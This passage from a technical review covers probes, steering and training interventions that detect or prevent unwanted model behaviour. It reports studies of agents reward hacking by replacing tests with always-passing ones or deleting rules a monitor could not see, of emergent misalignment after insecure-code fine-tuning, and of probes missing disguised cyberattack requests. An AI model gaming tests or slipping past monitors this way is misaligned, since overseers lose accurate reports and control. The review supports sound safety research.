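R² is the squared correlation between the concept and the reading along the direction, and V is how much activations vary along it. Setting γ to 0 gives the best detector, 1 gives the difference of means, and very large values give the direction of greatest overall variation. The best detector gave the lowest accuracy, 61–63%. As γ increased, accuracy rose, levelled off between 1 and 2, and then fell. Fel and colleagues argue that the best detector tends to lie along directions in which activations barely vary, so a penalty there leaves the classifier free to use the background through directions that vary more.

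Sadeghi and Becker found a similar split in language models, using steering instead of a penalty. They computed (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δ, where I is the identity matrix, and increased λ to move gradually from the detector to the difference of means. In the toy layer, λ = 1 gives (1, −0.4), which cuts the angle from 39 to 22 degrees. To compare directions fairly, they set the strength of each so that all changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount, then measured their effects.

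The researchers tested two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment, in three models. In every case, the direction that detected the concept best was not the one that steered best. Directions closer to the difference of means steered better. For truthfulness, the best detector had only 21–64% of the steering effect of the difference of means. For sentiment, it steered about as well, and directions between the two steered even better, but that advantage shrank or disappeared when the researchers fitted and steered on the same kind of text.

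The choice between the difference of means and the direction of a logistic probe sometimes hardly matters. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared the two directions in a Llama and a Qwen model. For compassion, the cosine between them was 0.98 or higher. For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama but only 0.80 in Qwen, where the two groups of examples overlapped more. A cosine of 0.80 corresponds to an angle of 37 degrees, almost as large as in the toy layer. Developers can compute the cosine in seconds and, if the directions differ, use the probe for detection and the difference of means for training.

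### Testing on new inputs

A training signal has to keep working on the model's outputs as training changes them. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) show in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* how badly a change in inputs can affect a probe. They built probes at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of them only on short prompts, of up to 10,000 tokens, then tested them on prompts that placed such a request before, after or in the middle of very large amounts of code.

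A linear probe that averaged its score over all tokens missed 14% of the attacks in short prompts and 99% in long ones. Averaging dilutes the signal more as prompts get longer. If 20 tokens score 3 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.6 in a prompt of 100 tokens but 0.0006 in one of 100,000. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, still missed 88% of the attacks in long prompts.

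Using the highest-scoring tokens instead of an average fixes the dilution but can cause false alarms, because a long text is more likely to contain a stray high score. One probe of this type caught every long attack but also flagged 44% of harmless long prompts. The researchers' preferred design averages scores over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. It missed 3% of long attacks and flagged about 1% of harmless long prompts, although its training data included no long prompts. Training the attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but made training 22 times as expensive.

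Disguised attacks remained hard to detect. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote the requests as parts of a story, the preferred probe missed 42%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a judge, missed 21%. But probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a judge, because they use activations the model has already computed. Using the probe for clear cases and sending the other 8% to Gemini 2.5 Flash produced fewer errors than using either alone, though the margin was uncertain.

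Google uses such probes to catch misuse, not to train Gemini. The result still matters for training because reinforcement learning can make answers much longer than the ones a developer used to fit her probe. How she combines scores across tokens may also matter for predicting reward hacking. Meek and colleagues noticed that readings along their direction became volatile shortly before a hack, so they suspect the highest reading predicts hacking better than the average one.

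Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports better transfer. Goodfire computed a difference of means from simple, artificial code examples and used it to build probes for agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools. It tested three of the most capable open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50–96% of attempts. Its definition of hacking includes reasoning about hidden tests and copying a memorised solution despite instructions to solve the problem, so a narrower definition would give lower rates.

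According to Goodfire, the probes generalise well beyond the examples used to build them and catch hacks that a language model misses when it monitors the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before acting. The company considers such a monitor too slow and expensive for the volume of text that agents produce, whereas probes can run in real time and could stop a hack in progress.

Goodfire checked what its direction represents by finding the internet texts that activated it most. One described computer makers who tune processors to do well on a speed test, and another described an image-translation system that cheated by hiding information in its own output. Both texts are about gaming a measure and have little to do with programming tests, which suggests that the direction isn't tied to the vocabulary of the code examples. However, a few selected texts can't show how often the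 direction responds to something else.

Even if a probe's direction still works on new data, the cut-off score chosen on the old data may not. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested harmfulness probes for four models on two datasets. A cut-off that flagged 90% of the unsafe prompts in the first dataset flagged 19–34% of those in the second. A developer who turns scores into rewards should therefore recheck the scale of the scores on each new kind of task.

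### Testing by steering

Meek and colleagues tested whether their direction affects behaviour by capping the model's activations along it, subtracting any excess over a set limit. On tasks that the model could pass only by cheating, it cheated in 27% of 60 attempts without a cap and in 0–10% with caps of varying strictness. With the caps, it solved 72–77% of the original, solvable tasks, compared with 75% without them.

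Because the direction also reflects finishing the task, some of the drop in hacking may come from the model giving up sooner. The steady results on solvable tasks suggest that it didn't give up on work it could do. Outside programming, subtracting the direction reduced hacking on text tasks from 42% to 28%, after the researchers used 91 examples to find a suitable strength. When they added the direction while the model wrote short stories, the characters lied more often.

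A steering test needs a comparison with random directions, since any strong steering can change what a model does. Sadeghi and Becker steered three models toward admitting that they didn't know an answer. On questions that a model had answered wrongly and inconsistently, this raised the rate at which it declined to answer by 18–44 percentage points. A random direction with the same effect on unrelated text raised it by only 1–9 points.

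A probe can detect truth accurately even if adding its direction to the model barely changes the model's behaviour. In Jayabahu's game, adding the direction of the perfect truth probe to the lying Gemma model made at most 2 answers in 1,000 truthful. In a Gemma model that lied because of its instructions, the probe trained only on allies changed behaviour more than the better truth detector did. A steering test may also fail because the push was too weak or in the wrong layer. With a stronger push, the truth direction made another model, Qwen2.5-14B, answer truthfully in 57% of the rival conversations in which the true bit was 1.

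### Signs of a bad signal

One warning sign is a direction that responds mainly to formatting. Fel and colleagues found that the tokens that most activated their sycophancy direction were mostly sentence boundaries and boilerplate. On replies that a judge had labelled sycophantic, its pattern of activity looked like that of a random direction. But steering with it changed sycophancy, and it later worked in a reliance penalty. A developer who sees this pattern shouldn't use the direction to find sycophantic passages, but should run a steering test before discarding it.

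Another sign is that the probe reacts to alarming words. *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that probes for harmful requests flagged 40–80% of harmless prompts such as "How to kill a Python process". Choosing another layer is unlikely to help, because probes at the first, middle and last layers all did much worse on unfamiliar data. Using such a probe as a reward would teach a model to avoid certain words or topics, even harmless ones.

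Comparing the probe with a classifier given only the text can expose this problem, but the comparison should include data from a different source. On the first dataset in *Linear Probes Transfer*, the harmfulness probes reached AUROCs of 0.88–0.93, well above the best text classifier's 0.73. On the second, the probes fell to 0.67–0.84, compared with 0.64 for a text classifier trained on the same examples. The probes also flagged 29–42% of the second dataset's harmless prompts that sounded dangerous.

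A weak probe score is a reason to doubt a signal, even if the score is statistically significant. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) studied activation directions for giving in when a user disputes an answer. Removing a direction with a probe score of 0.632, clearly better than chance, changed nothing, and neither did removing one that scored 0.710. Removing a direction that scored 0.778 made the model change its answer 4.8 percentage points less often. Three directions are too few to set a general minimum score, but they show that a signal can carry information about a behaviour without influencing it.

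The clearest reason to reject a direction as a training target is that steering along it has no more effect than steering along a random one. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) took a direction from a probe that detected whether an error in a model's reasoning carried through to later steps. Adding or subtracting this direction at a range of strengths changed the error rate no more than random directions did. Such a probe might still help flag answers to check, but a training penalty along its direction would be unlikely to prevent the errors.

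## Auditing the training data and choosing where to intervene

A developer with working concept directions can apply them to a dataset before training on it. She can use them to find which concepts separate the preferred answers from the rejected ones, and decide which of those the model should learn. *Anatomy of Post-Training*, which Goodfire researchers released in June 2026, applies this idea to Dolci, a public preference dataset for the OLMo 3 models. It also compares several ways to stop a model from learning an unwanted concept.

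### Finding out what a model will learn

The researchers first ran about 260,000 pairs of answers through a Llama-3.1-8B model that had finished supervised fine-tuning but not preference training. For each answer, they recorded how often each SAE feature was active. Because an SAE often splits one concept into many narrow features, they grouped features that tend to be active in the same texts, which gave 814 groups.

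They then sorted the pairs into 512 topics by which groups were active in either answer. They ignored which answer was preferred, because otherwise the topics would already reflect the difference that the next step tests for.

For each pair, a group's score is the share of its features active only in the preferred answer, minus the share active only in the rejected answer. Suppose a group has ten features related to refusing. If one is active only in the preferred answer and four only in the rejected one, the score is −0.3. If the group's average score is −0.3 for pairs about weapons and 0.02 for all other pairs, the difference is −0.32, so on this topic the data favour answers that refuse less. The comparison with other pairs matters because preferred answers may be longer throughout the dataset, which makes almost any feature more likely to be active in them.

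The researchers used a Welch test, which compares two averages without assuming that both groups vary equally, to measure the strength of the evidence for each difference. They also split the data in half and dropped any difference that changed sign between the halves. They ranked the rest by effect size, using the smaller of the two halves' effects, because even a trivial difference can be statistically significant in a very large topic. A language model labelled the groups and topics so that a person could look through the ranking, read examples and choose which concepts to allow.

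A second version of the audit first groups the features active in prompts. It then tests how preferred and rejected answers differ when one of these groups is strongly active in the prompt. This can distinguish data that favour refusing dangerous requests from data that favour refusing ordinary requests for advice. It also finds rarer patterns, which often appear in about 0.1% of the data.

To check the predictions, the researchers trained the model on Dolci with DPO and compared its answers before and after. The first version's predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how much the feature groups changed, and the second version's for 58%. The test prompts came from Dolci, so the predictions may be less accurate on other prompts.

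The first version found pairs in which the preferred answer complied with a dangerous request. DPO on these data did make the model less resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. The model's share of harmful answers rose from 15.7% to 21.7% on a set of safety tests that includes many jailbreaks.

The second version found four narrower problems: flattering people who ask about physics, naming the benchmark a question comes from, writing crude fan fiction, and adding web links, almost all of them made up, to answers on sensitive topics. In one physics pair, a user complains that nobody properly explains what a photon is, and the preferred answer calls this concern "profoundly valid". All four behaviours became more common after DPO.

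### The formula behind the interventions

Preference training rewards good answers while a KL penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. In the ideal case, it finds the probabilities π that maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer, r is the reward, E is the average over the model's answers, and π₀ gives the starting model's probabilities. The solution is

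π\*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute π\* into the objective, which becomes β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π\*). Only the second part depends on π, and it is best when π equals π\*. Researchers call this solution an exponential tilt, because it multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward.

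If the reward is a sum of parts for different concepts, the tilt is a product of factors, one for each concept:

π\* ∝ π₀ × exp(r_wanted / β) × exp(r_flattery / β)

To explain away flattery is to cancel the last factor, so that the model has no reason to become more flattering.

Suppose two answers start out equally likely, β is 0.5, and the flattering answer gets 0.5 more reward. Training multiplies its odds by exp(0.5 / 0.5), or about 2.72, which raises its probability to 2.72 / 3.72, or 73%. Subtracting 0.5 for flattery restores 50%. Now suppose the flattering answer is also more accurate and gets another 0.2 for accuracy. Training makes it 80% likely without the correction and 60% likely with it, so the model still learns to prefer the more accurate answer.

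A developer can cancel the unwanted factor in four places. The most direct is the reward, from which she subtracts a flattery score. DPO has no separate reward, so she changes its loss for each pair to

−log σ( β × Δ + λ × (s⁺ − s⁻) )

Here Δ is the expression in square brackets in the original DPO loss, s⁺ and s⁻ are the flattery scores of the preferred and rejected answers, and λ sets the strength of the correction. The size of the update is proportional to 1 minus the value of σ. At the start of training Δ is 0, so this factor is 0.5 without the correction. If the preferred answer is more flattering and the correction adds 2, the factor falls to 0.12 and the pair changes the weights much less.

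She can also change the data by removing examples, or single words, that score high for flattery. The remaining preferences should then depend less on flattery.

The other two options change the starting probabilities during training. In inoculation prompting, she adds an instruction to flatter. If the instruction alone makes the flattering answer 73% likely, the model already matches the data, so its weights hardly need to change. When she removes the instruction after training, the probability should return to about 50%. Steering the model's activations toward flattery during training has the same effect.

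All this assumes that each concept makes a separate contribution to the reward. If flattery overlaps with politeness, subtracting one also removes some of the other.

Developers who use a reward model can't simply read these contributions from it either. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) studied two open reward models that compute their score as a weighted sum of the final activations, so the score can be divided exactly among the model's components. It compared each component's share with the change in the score after swapping that component's activations between a preferred and a rejected answer. The rank correlation between the two measures was −0.26 in one model and −0.03 in the other, where 1 would mean identical rankings. A component's share of the score therefore didn't indicate how much the score depended on it.

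### A test with planted traits

To test the four interventions, *Anatomy of Post-Training* planted five traits in the training data for Llama-3.1-8B: mentioning goblins, cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence and avoiding taking sides. For each trait, the researchers rewrote 5% of the answers used in supervised fine-tuning. They also replaced the answers to 5% of the DPO prompts with pairs in which the preferred answer showed the trait and the rejected one was neutral. They changed both stages because DPO mostly strengthens behavior the model already shows occasionally.

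The planting worked. After training on the goblin data, for example, the model mentioned goblins in half of its answers to benchmark questions. The researchers then repeated DPO with each intervention. All the interventions except the prompts used difference-of-means directions. Removing whole examples would have restored the original data, so the filter removed individual words that scored above a cut-off.

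Changing the prompt, the activations or the reward reduced the traits fairly consistently. Token filtering worked less well for broad traits. A filter can remove the word "goblin", but an overconfident tone may run through a whole answer without any single word scoring high.

The test was easier than a real case in one respect. The same language model wrote both the planted answers and the examples used to derive the directions, so the answers to be detected were much like those examples.

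### Results on real preference data

The researchers next tried to undo changes that ordinary DPO on Dolci had caused. One was heavier formatting, which they could measure by searching the text for bold type, emoji, tables, horizontal lines and dashes. Token filtering and reward shaping (their name for correcting the reward) were among the best methods for undoing it. Token filtering suits this task because formatting sits in a few identifiable tokens, which the filter can remove.

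Targeting one kind of formatting usually reduced the others too. A linear probe trained to find bold type, for example, acted more like a detector of formatting in general. Using SAE features had fewer side effects but removed less of the targeted formatting, probably because a single feature covers only some uses of bold type.

To address the weaker safeguards, the researchers computed a refusal direction from each model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts. They tried removing the 5% of preference pairs in which the rejected answer's refusal score most exceeded the preferred answer's. They also tried keeping all pairs and using the scores to correct the reward. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers and, in brackets, the percentage of harmless requests that the model answered. Tulu 3 was trained on its own preference data, and the other three models were trained on Dolci.

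| Model | Before DPO | Ordinary DPO | Filtering | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7 (89) | 21.7 (99) | 15.6 (96) | 4.0 (84) |
| OLMo 3 7B | 12.0 (90) | 13.2 (98) | 5.8 (93) | 1.4 (80) |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 9.0 (90) | 14.3 (100) | 5.1 (98) | 3.4 (96) |
| Tulu 3 70B | 7.4 (88) | 19.7 (98) | 5.0 (94) | 0.3 (86) |

*Anatomy of Post-Training* favours reward shaping, which produced the fewest harmful answers. But in three of the four models, reward shaping also made the model refuse more harmless requests than it had before DPO. Filtering removed most of the added harm in every model and lowered scores on harmless requests by at most 5 points, so it looks like the better first choice unless harmful answers would be especially damaging. Both methods kept benchmark accuracy within about one percentage point of ordinary DPO. Steering gave less consistent results, and inoculation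 prompting often gave no improvement.

Reward shaping lets a developer push a concept further than the data alone would. The researchers used it to make a model more playful, but accuracy fell as the correction grew stronger. The same method barely changed general sycophancy, for which they found little signal in the data.

The interventions did much less for the four narrow behaviours. DPO increased the number of made-up links in answers to 100 prompts from 37 to 412. The best fix used a plain text search to delete every pair whose preferred answer contained a link. It lowered the count to 354, the only statistically reliable improvement among the four behaviours. Reward shaping left between 399 and 429 made-up links. Removing the group of prompts behind the model's ability to name benchmarks didn't help, and the rate at which it named them went from 25% to 28%.

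The SAE features were therefore more useful for finding these problems than for fixing them. One reason may be that the model also learns the behaviours outside DPO. The researchers found a much larger group of similar fan fiction in the supervised fine-tuning data, which their changes to DPO did not affect.

### Tracing a behaviour to training examples

The audits above start from the data. A developer can also start from a behaviour and look for the examples that cause it. The classical tool is the influence function, which estimates how a model would change if one training example counted slightly more. It usually measures the effect on a single test answer, which tends to favour examples that share that answer's wording. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, measure the effect on a concept direction instead:

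influence(z) = −∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is the training example and ∇L(z) is the gradient of its loss. For a test input x, f(x) is the reading along the concept direction, and ∇f(x) is how that reading changes with each weight. H describes how the gradient of the training loss changes as the weights change, and multiplying by H⁻¹ estimates where the weights would settle. The minus sign is there because training moves the weights against the gradient.

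In one case, a model answered a question about revenge with advice on buying a weapon that also mentioned identity checks and privacy law. The classical method pointed to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food. Concept Influence, using a direction for "evil", pointed to examples about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

Calculating H⁻¹ takes a lot of compute, so Kowal and colleagues also derived two approximations. The first takes the activations for the training answer, subtracts those for the answer the model would currently give, and measures the difference along the concept direction. The second uses only the activations for the training answer. It is faster because the model doesn't have to generate an answer, but it can give a high score to an example that only shows what the model already does. For 1,000 examples, the full method took 1,170 seconds, not counting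 the preparation of H⁻¹, while the first approximation took 142 seconds and the second took 57.

The researchers tested the methods on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow flawed data, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. They used four datasets in which half the examples were flawed, removed the examples that each method ranked highest, and retrained. Concept Influence reduced the "evil" score most on all four. The approximations worked well when the flawed examples resembled the behaviour, as with bad medical advice. They were much less reliable for incorrect maths solutions, where the fastest one sometimes failed completely. Maths mistakes don't resemble evil behaviour, so the model's activations on them may show little of the concept even if training on them makes the model behave worse.

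On ordinary data, the fastest method did best. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on OpenAssistant, a collection of human-written conversations, 2–3% of them toxic. Training on the full dataset raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its "evil" score from 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on the 5% of examples that the fastest method rated safest also raised the instruction-following score to 67, but raised the "evil" score only to 0.8. This safety gain is small in absolute terms.

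### Compared with a model that only reads the text

A language model could also audit the data by reading it. Xiao and Aranguri (2026) compared the two approaches in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, using the 378,341 preference pairs behind OLMo 2. They had grouped prompts and training pairs with similar changes in activations, without first naming a behaviour to look for, and found that DPO made the 7B model answer some harmful requests if the user added a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words".

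The researchers then computed a difference-of-means direction from harmful and harmless answers to 150 prompts that triggered the behaviour. For each training pair, they subtracted the activations for the rejected answer from those for the preferred one and measured how closely the result aligned with this direction. A second method ranked pairs by how much more toxic the judge rated the preferred answer than the rejected one, and a third compared gradients. The researchers removed the top-ranked pairs, retrained the model and measured the percentage of its answers that were harmful. With the full data, this was 7.6%.

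| Pairs removed | Direction | Judge | Gradients | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 3.8 | 6.8 |
| 12,000 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 3.1 | 8.2 |
| 30,000 | 2.9 | 3.6 | 5.8 | 6.7 |

The judge did better when the researchers removed few pairs, and the direction did slightly better when they removed many. Removing random pairs gave results from 6.7% to 8.2%, so differences of less than a point may be due to chance. The judge's lead at 3,000 pairs is therefore more convincing than the direction's lead at 30,000.

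The direction had a clearer advantage when the researchers kept the 30,000 pairs but swapped the preferred and rejected answers. Harmful answers fell to 1.7%, compared with 3.7% when they used the judge's ranking. However, swapping that many pairs lowered maths scores by about 4 points, even when they chose the pairs at random.

Ranking the whole dataset cost about $30 with the direction and $500 with the judge. The $30 doesn't include the cost of building the direction. To build it, the researchers had one language model write 8,000 prompts, sampled 100 answers to each under several conditions, and had another language model rate the answers. For a single audit of a behaviour that is easy to describe, the judge may therefore be simpler and no more expensive. The direction becomes cheaper when a developer reuses it on more data.

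The case for using internals is stronger when nobody knows what to look for. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) hid ten texts with odd combinations, such as Croatian with many emoji, among 990 ordinary ones. They recovered the combinations by searching for SAE features that often occurred together. A language model asked to find correlations in the same texts sometimes missed them, depending on the order of the texts. In a separate task of describing how two sets of texts differ, the SAE method found larger differences at between a half and an eighth of the cost.

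The researchers also found a pattern in Tulu 3's fine-tuning data that the language model had missed. Prompts with features for maths and lists tended to have answers with a feature for hope, because many maths solutions included the phrase "I hope it is correct". Tulu 3 had learned to write this phrase too, and sometimes used it when answering coding questions that, like the maths prompts, had several parts and a named character.

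The SAE used for this kind of audit can come from a different model than the one being trained. Jiang and colleagues used one built for Llama 3.3 70B to analyze all their texts. But an audit can only find concepts for which the SAE has features. About 4,000 of this SAE's 65,536 features had no label, possibly because its developer, Goodfire, had removed many features for harmful content, the ones a safety audit would need most.

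## Changing activations and gradients during fine-tuning

Developers may be unable to find every harmful example in a dataset, or may need those examples because they also teach the model something else. They can then keep the data and change the model's activations or gradients during training, undoing the change before deploying the model. Researchers have tested these methods mostly on emergent misalignment, in which training a model to misbehave in one narrow way makes it misbehave in general.

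### A narrow fault that spreads

Betley and colleagues discovered the problem in 2025, when they fine-tuned models on coding tasks whose answers contained security holes the user hadn't asked for. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, measured the effect in Qwen2.5-7B. They trained separate copies of the model on insecure code and on subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice, with 5,400 examples in each dataset. They asked eight open-ended questions, each in three formats, and a judge model scored the answers for alignment and coherence. Before training, 0.1% of the answers were coherent but misaligned. The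 share rose to 4% after training on insecure code and to 20–26% after training on the three kinds of advice.

Harmless training data can also cause emergent misalignment. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found a weaker form of it in GPT-4.1 after training the model on answers that expressed odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. A very small change to the weights can also be enough. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that researchers produced the effect with a single rank-1 adapter, the simplest kind of add-on matrix.

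One explanation is that being bad in general is easier to learn than being bad only at code. According to research that Kaczér and colleagues cite, the general solution needs smaller weight changes and is more stable.

Repairing a model after fine-tuning works only partly. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its share of misaligned answers from 0 to 41%. Steering the fine-tuned model toward honesty lowered the share to 21–24%, depending on the steering method.

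### Adding the trait during training

Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, proposed preventing the damage by adding the unwanted trait to the activations during training. Their tool is the persona vector, a difference-of-means direction for a character trait. For malice, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Ask the model questions that invite malice, once with a system prompt telling it to be evil and once with a prompt telling it to be helpful.
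2. Have a judge model keep only the answers that fit their prompt.
3. Average the activations over the answer tokens in each set, layer by layer, and subtract the helpful average from the evil one.
4. Fine-tune the model on the risky data while adding the resulting vector at one layer, for every token.
5. Stop adding the vector once training ends.

Step 4 replaces the activations h with

h′ = h + εv

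where v is the persona vector and ε sets the strength. This is preventative steering. Ordinary run-time steering against malice would subtract the same vector while the model is in use.

A toy example shows why adding malice during training can prevent a model from learning it. Let a be the amount of malice that the weights produce, starting at 0, and suppose that fitting the data requires a total of 1. The loss is (a − 1)², so ordinary training raises a to 1. Steering adds s to the total, so the loss becomes (a + s − 1)². If s is 1, the loss is already zero and a stays at 0. If s is 2, training lowers a to −1, so once the steering stops, the model has less malice than it had before training.

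Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, found much the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B. They fine-tuned it on openly malicious answers, such as advice to open someone's mind by making them doubt their own sanity. The gradient pushed the activations further toward malice without steering and away from it with steering, and the loss was lowest near the steering strength at which the push changed direction. Forcing this part of the gradient to point toward or away from malice made the model learn more or less malice, as expected. But removing it only weakened the protection from steering, so the toy model leaves out something that also matters.

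On a malice scale from 0 to 100, the trained model scored 92 without steering and 33 with a steering strength of 2. On milder data, steering reduced the score from 34 to 1. Neither a random vector nor one for sycophancy gave much protection, even at the same length as the malice vector. The protection therefore depends on the vector representing roughly the right trait.

Steering can also stop a model from learning things the developer wants it to learn. Grant and colleagues rewrote the malicious answers in capital letters and checked whether the model still learned to use capitals. The model wrote 99% of its letters in capitals without steering and 51% at a steering strength of 2. Higher strengths prevented nearly all the malice but also most of the capitals.

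### Effects on other behaviour

Kaczér and colleagues compared preventative steering with other defences. They tested inoculation prompting, which asks for the unwanted trait in the training prompts, as well as a KL penalty and a penalty on changes in the activations. They also mixed in 5% harmless examples, chosen because misaligned models assigned them a much lower probability than an aligned model did. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions and, in brackets, to questions like those in the training data. A high number in brackets means the model still learned the narrow task.

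| Defence | Code | Legal | Medical | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 (52) | 25.3 (23) | 19.8 (52) | 26.3 (17) |
| Preventative steering | 0.1 (51) | 1.0 (4) | 0.2 (30) | 1.8 (6) |
| KL penalty | 0.4 (26) | 2.2 (9) | 1.6 (36) | 2.0 (7) |
| Selected harmless data | 0.3 (53) | 0.8 (22) | 1.5 (52) | 1.3 (18) |
| Inoculation prompting | 1.9 (53) | 16.5 (18) | 9.8 (52) | 17.9 (15) |
| Penalty on activation changes | 3.6 (53) | 26.8 (22) | 20.2 (51) | 24.4 (18) |

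Steering removed 97% of the general misalignment on average, but it also stopped much of the narrow learning, except on the code. The selected data removed 94% and left the narrow learning intact, so Kaczér and colleagues prefer this method, which doesn't use activations. Each figure comes from one training run, so the small gap between 97% and 94% means little.

Steering did no harm on two ordinary tasks. One was arithmetic with the meanings of the operators swapped, which the model couldn't learn at all under the KL penalty. The other was answering questions in Faroese, where accuracy was 49% with steering and 42% without.

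However, steering failed badly in reinforcement learning. GRPO raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B on school maths problems from 66% to 91%, but with an evil vector at strength 1, accuracy stayed at 66%, and at strength 5 it fell to 38%. A likely reason is that the model writes its own training answers, so the vector can affect what it learns from, which can't happen in supervised fine-tuning. The model may also learn a way of solving problems that works only while the vector is present.

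Chen and Arditi recommended preventative steering partly because it preserved scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested how it affects refusals. They fine-tuned three Qwen and Llama models on data that taught either sycophancy or hallucination, and steered with the matching vector at strengths up to 3. Within each series of strengths, MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points.

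At the highest strength, the hallucination score was still 70–95%. But the success rate of harmful requests on one benchmark fell from 61% to 22% in Llama, and from 72% to 4% and from 91% to 6% in the two Qwen models. So the vector meant to prevent hallucination changed refusals more than it changed hallucination. Much of this change was probably the restoration of refusals that training on the hallucination data had weakened.

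Steering against sycophancy had smaller and less consistent effects. In Llama, the success rate of harmful requests rose from 8% to 12% on one benchmark and fell on another. Tang and colleagues ran each setting once, so some of these differences may be noise. Still, a developer who checked only MMLU and the target trait would have missed the large changes in refusals.

### Deleting a direction

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes the concept from the activations during training instead of adding it. If d is a concept direction of length 1, the method replaces h with

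h′ = h − (h·d)d

where h·d is the reading along the direction. Later layers then receive the same activations whatever that reading was. A change along d can't affect the loss, so the gradient along d is exactly zero and gradient descent has no reason to write the concept there. After training, the developer removes the deletion and the network can use the direction again.

Casademunt and colleagues looked for directions to delete among SAE features and the principal components of the activations, which are the directions of greatest variation. They reported about a tenfold reduction in emergent misalignment, with no loss of performance on the narrow task. The developer has to recognise which directions to delete, and training may re-encode a deleted concept along other directions.

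A smaller experiment suggests that the timing of the deletion can matter a great deal. *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) studied a model that had learned a behaviour from texts warning against it. Switching off four SAE features while the model was in use left the behaviour at 88%. Fine-tuning the model with the same features switched off reduced it to 0%, with a modest loss in coding ability. The extra fine-tuning may account for part of the difference.

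### Confining what the model learns

Gradient routing lets the model learn the unwanted behaviour, but only in parameters that the developer can later delete. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, do this by multiplying the gradients by a mask that depends on the training example. For an activation a and a mask m, a layer's output becomes

x = m·a + (1 − m)·stop(a)

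Here stop(a) has the same value as a but lets no gradient through. The output is therefore always a, but the gradient that reaches earlier weights is multiplied by m. Setting m to 0 for an example prevents that example from changing those weights.

To remove a topic, Cloud and colleagues add new neurons, let labelled examples of the topic update mainly those neurons, and delete them after training. They tested this on a small model trained on children's stories, with forests and trees as the topic. When they labelled only some of the forest stories, this method removed more of the topic than training without the labelled stories did. Their proposed explanation, which they call absorption, is that the new neurons, once they represent forests, also help predict the unlabelled forest stories. This would reduce the error on those stories, so the rest of the network would have less to learn from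 them.

The method also worked on a model with 0.7 billion parameters, in which the researchers routed 20 words related to virology. Deleting the chosen neurons damaged the whole model, so the researchers repaired it with a little ordinary training. They then tried to bring back the virology knowledge by training on two examples. Afterward, the loss on virology texts was still 0.18 higher than before the deletion, and the loss on ordinary texts was 0.03 higher. Leaving the 20 words out of the measurement hardly changed the result, so the model had lost more than those words. But the researchers found it hard to balance how much the model forgot against how well it did on everything else.

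*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to reward hacking in Qwen3-8B. The model had to combine given numbers into a target value, using each number once, and submit its solution along with the code that tests it. It could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, by deleting the rule about using each number once, or by substituting an easier problem. A monitor that read the submitted code could detect only the replaced tests.

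When the researchers reduced the reward for each hack the monitor detected, the model stopped replacing the test but deleted the rule in 26% of its answers, and the monitor detected none of these deletions.

In their own method, GRAFT, the reward does not depend on the monitor. The researchers add two sets of neurons to a frozen model, one to keep and one to delete. Answers that the monitor flags update only the second set, and all other answers update both. The researchers also train the first set alone on separate coding problems, so that it works without the second. With both sets active, the model replaced the test in up to 38% of its answers. After the researchers deleted the second set, hacks of every kind almost disappeared, and the model solved 16 percentage points more problems than before training. When all answers updated both sets, deleting one still left hacking at about 22%,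 so most of the benefit came from restricting flagged answers to the second set.

GRAFT probably prevented the undetected hacks here by leaving the detected one available. The model could already earn full reward by replacing the test, so it had little to gain from finding another hack. That can't explain the results of a second experiment, in which the researchers trained Qwen3-32B on a fixed set of coding transcripts. Half of the transcripts contained hacks, and the researchers labelled only a fifth of those hacks. When told to hack, the GRAFT model never did, while the untrained model and one trained on perfectly filtered data each hacked in about 30% of tasks. GRAFT also did better than inoculation adapters, which are add-on matrices that developers train to express the unwanted behaviour. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) proposed these as an alternative to steering vectors and prompts.

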